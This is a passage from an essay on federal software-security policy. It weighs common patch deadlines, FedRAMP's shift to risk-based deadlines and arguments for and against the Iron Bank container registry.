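Defenders of common rules answer that an outsider can enforce a number or a date, whereas an instruction to "be secure" is almost impossible to audit. Penalties also matter. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA's earlier directive on exploited flaws did not penalize agencies that missed its deadlines. A cloud service, however, can lose its FedRAMP certification. A shared baseline also saves work. In Federal News Network's *Platform One looks to enhance, build on software factory services* (2024), Maj. Matthew Jordan of Platform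 One, which runs Iron Bank, argues that one patch in the registry benefits everyone who uses the image.

An anonymous writer with Air Force experience has both questioned and defended the Iron Bank registry. Camdon Theory's *Iron Bank* questions whether "hardened" is the right word and asks who vets what. Camdon Theory's *Value of Trusted Sources* defends the registry because users can always find the Dockerfile behind an image and the hashes of the files copied into it. This is probably the strongest argument for Iron Bank, although it doesn't hold for images that vendors build themselves.

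FedRAMP has partly accepted the critics' case, acknowledging in its new rules that its older guidance dealt mostly with CVEs and left other weaknesses unaddressed. Lunato and Hughes, writing for Knox Systems, a seller of FedRAMP-compliant hosting, also favor risk-based deadlines over a single deadline for every flaw.

The change makes the rules more sensible but harder to enforce, because the provider now rates the flaws in its own systems. At Class C, a flaw with a harm rating of 4 that strangers can reach has a deadline of four days if the provider judges it likely exploitable and 64 days if not. This gives a busy team a reason to judge flaws not likely exploitable. Assessors could counter this by trying to exploit a random sample of the flaws with that rating.
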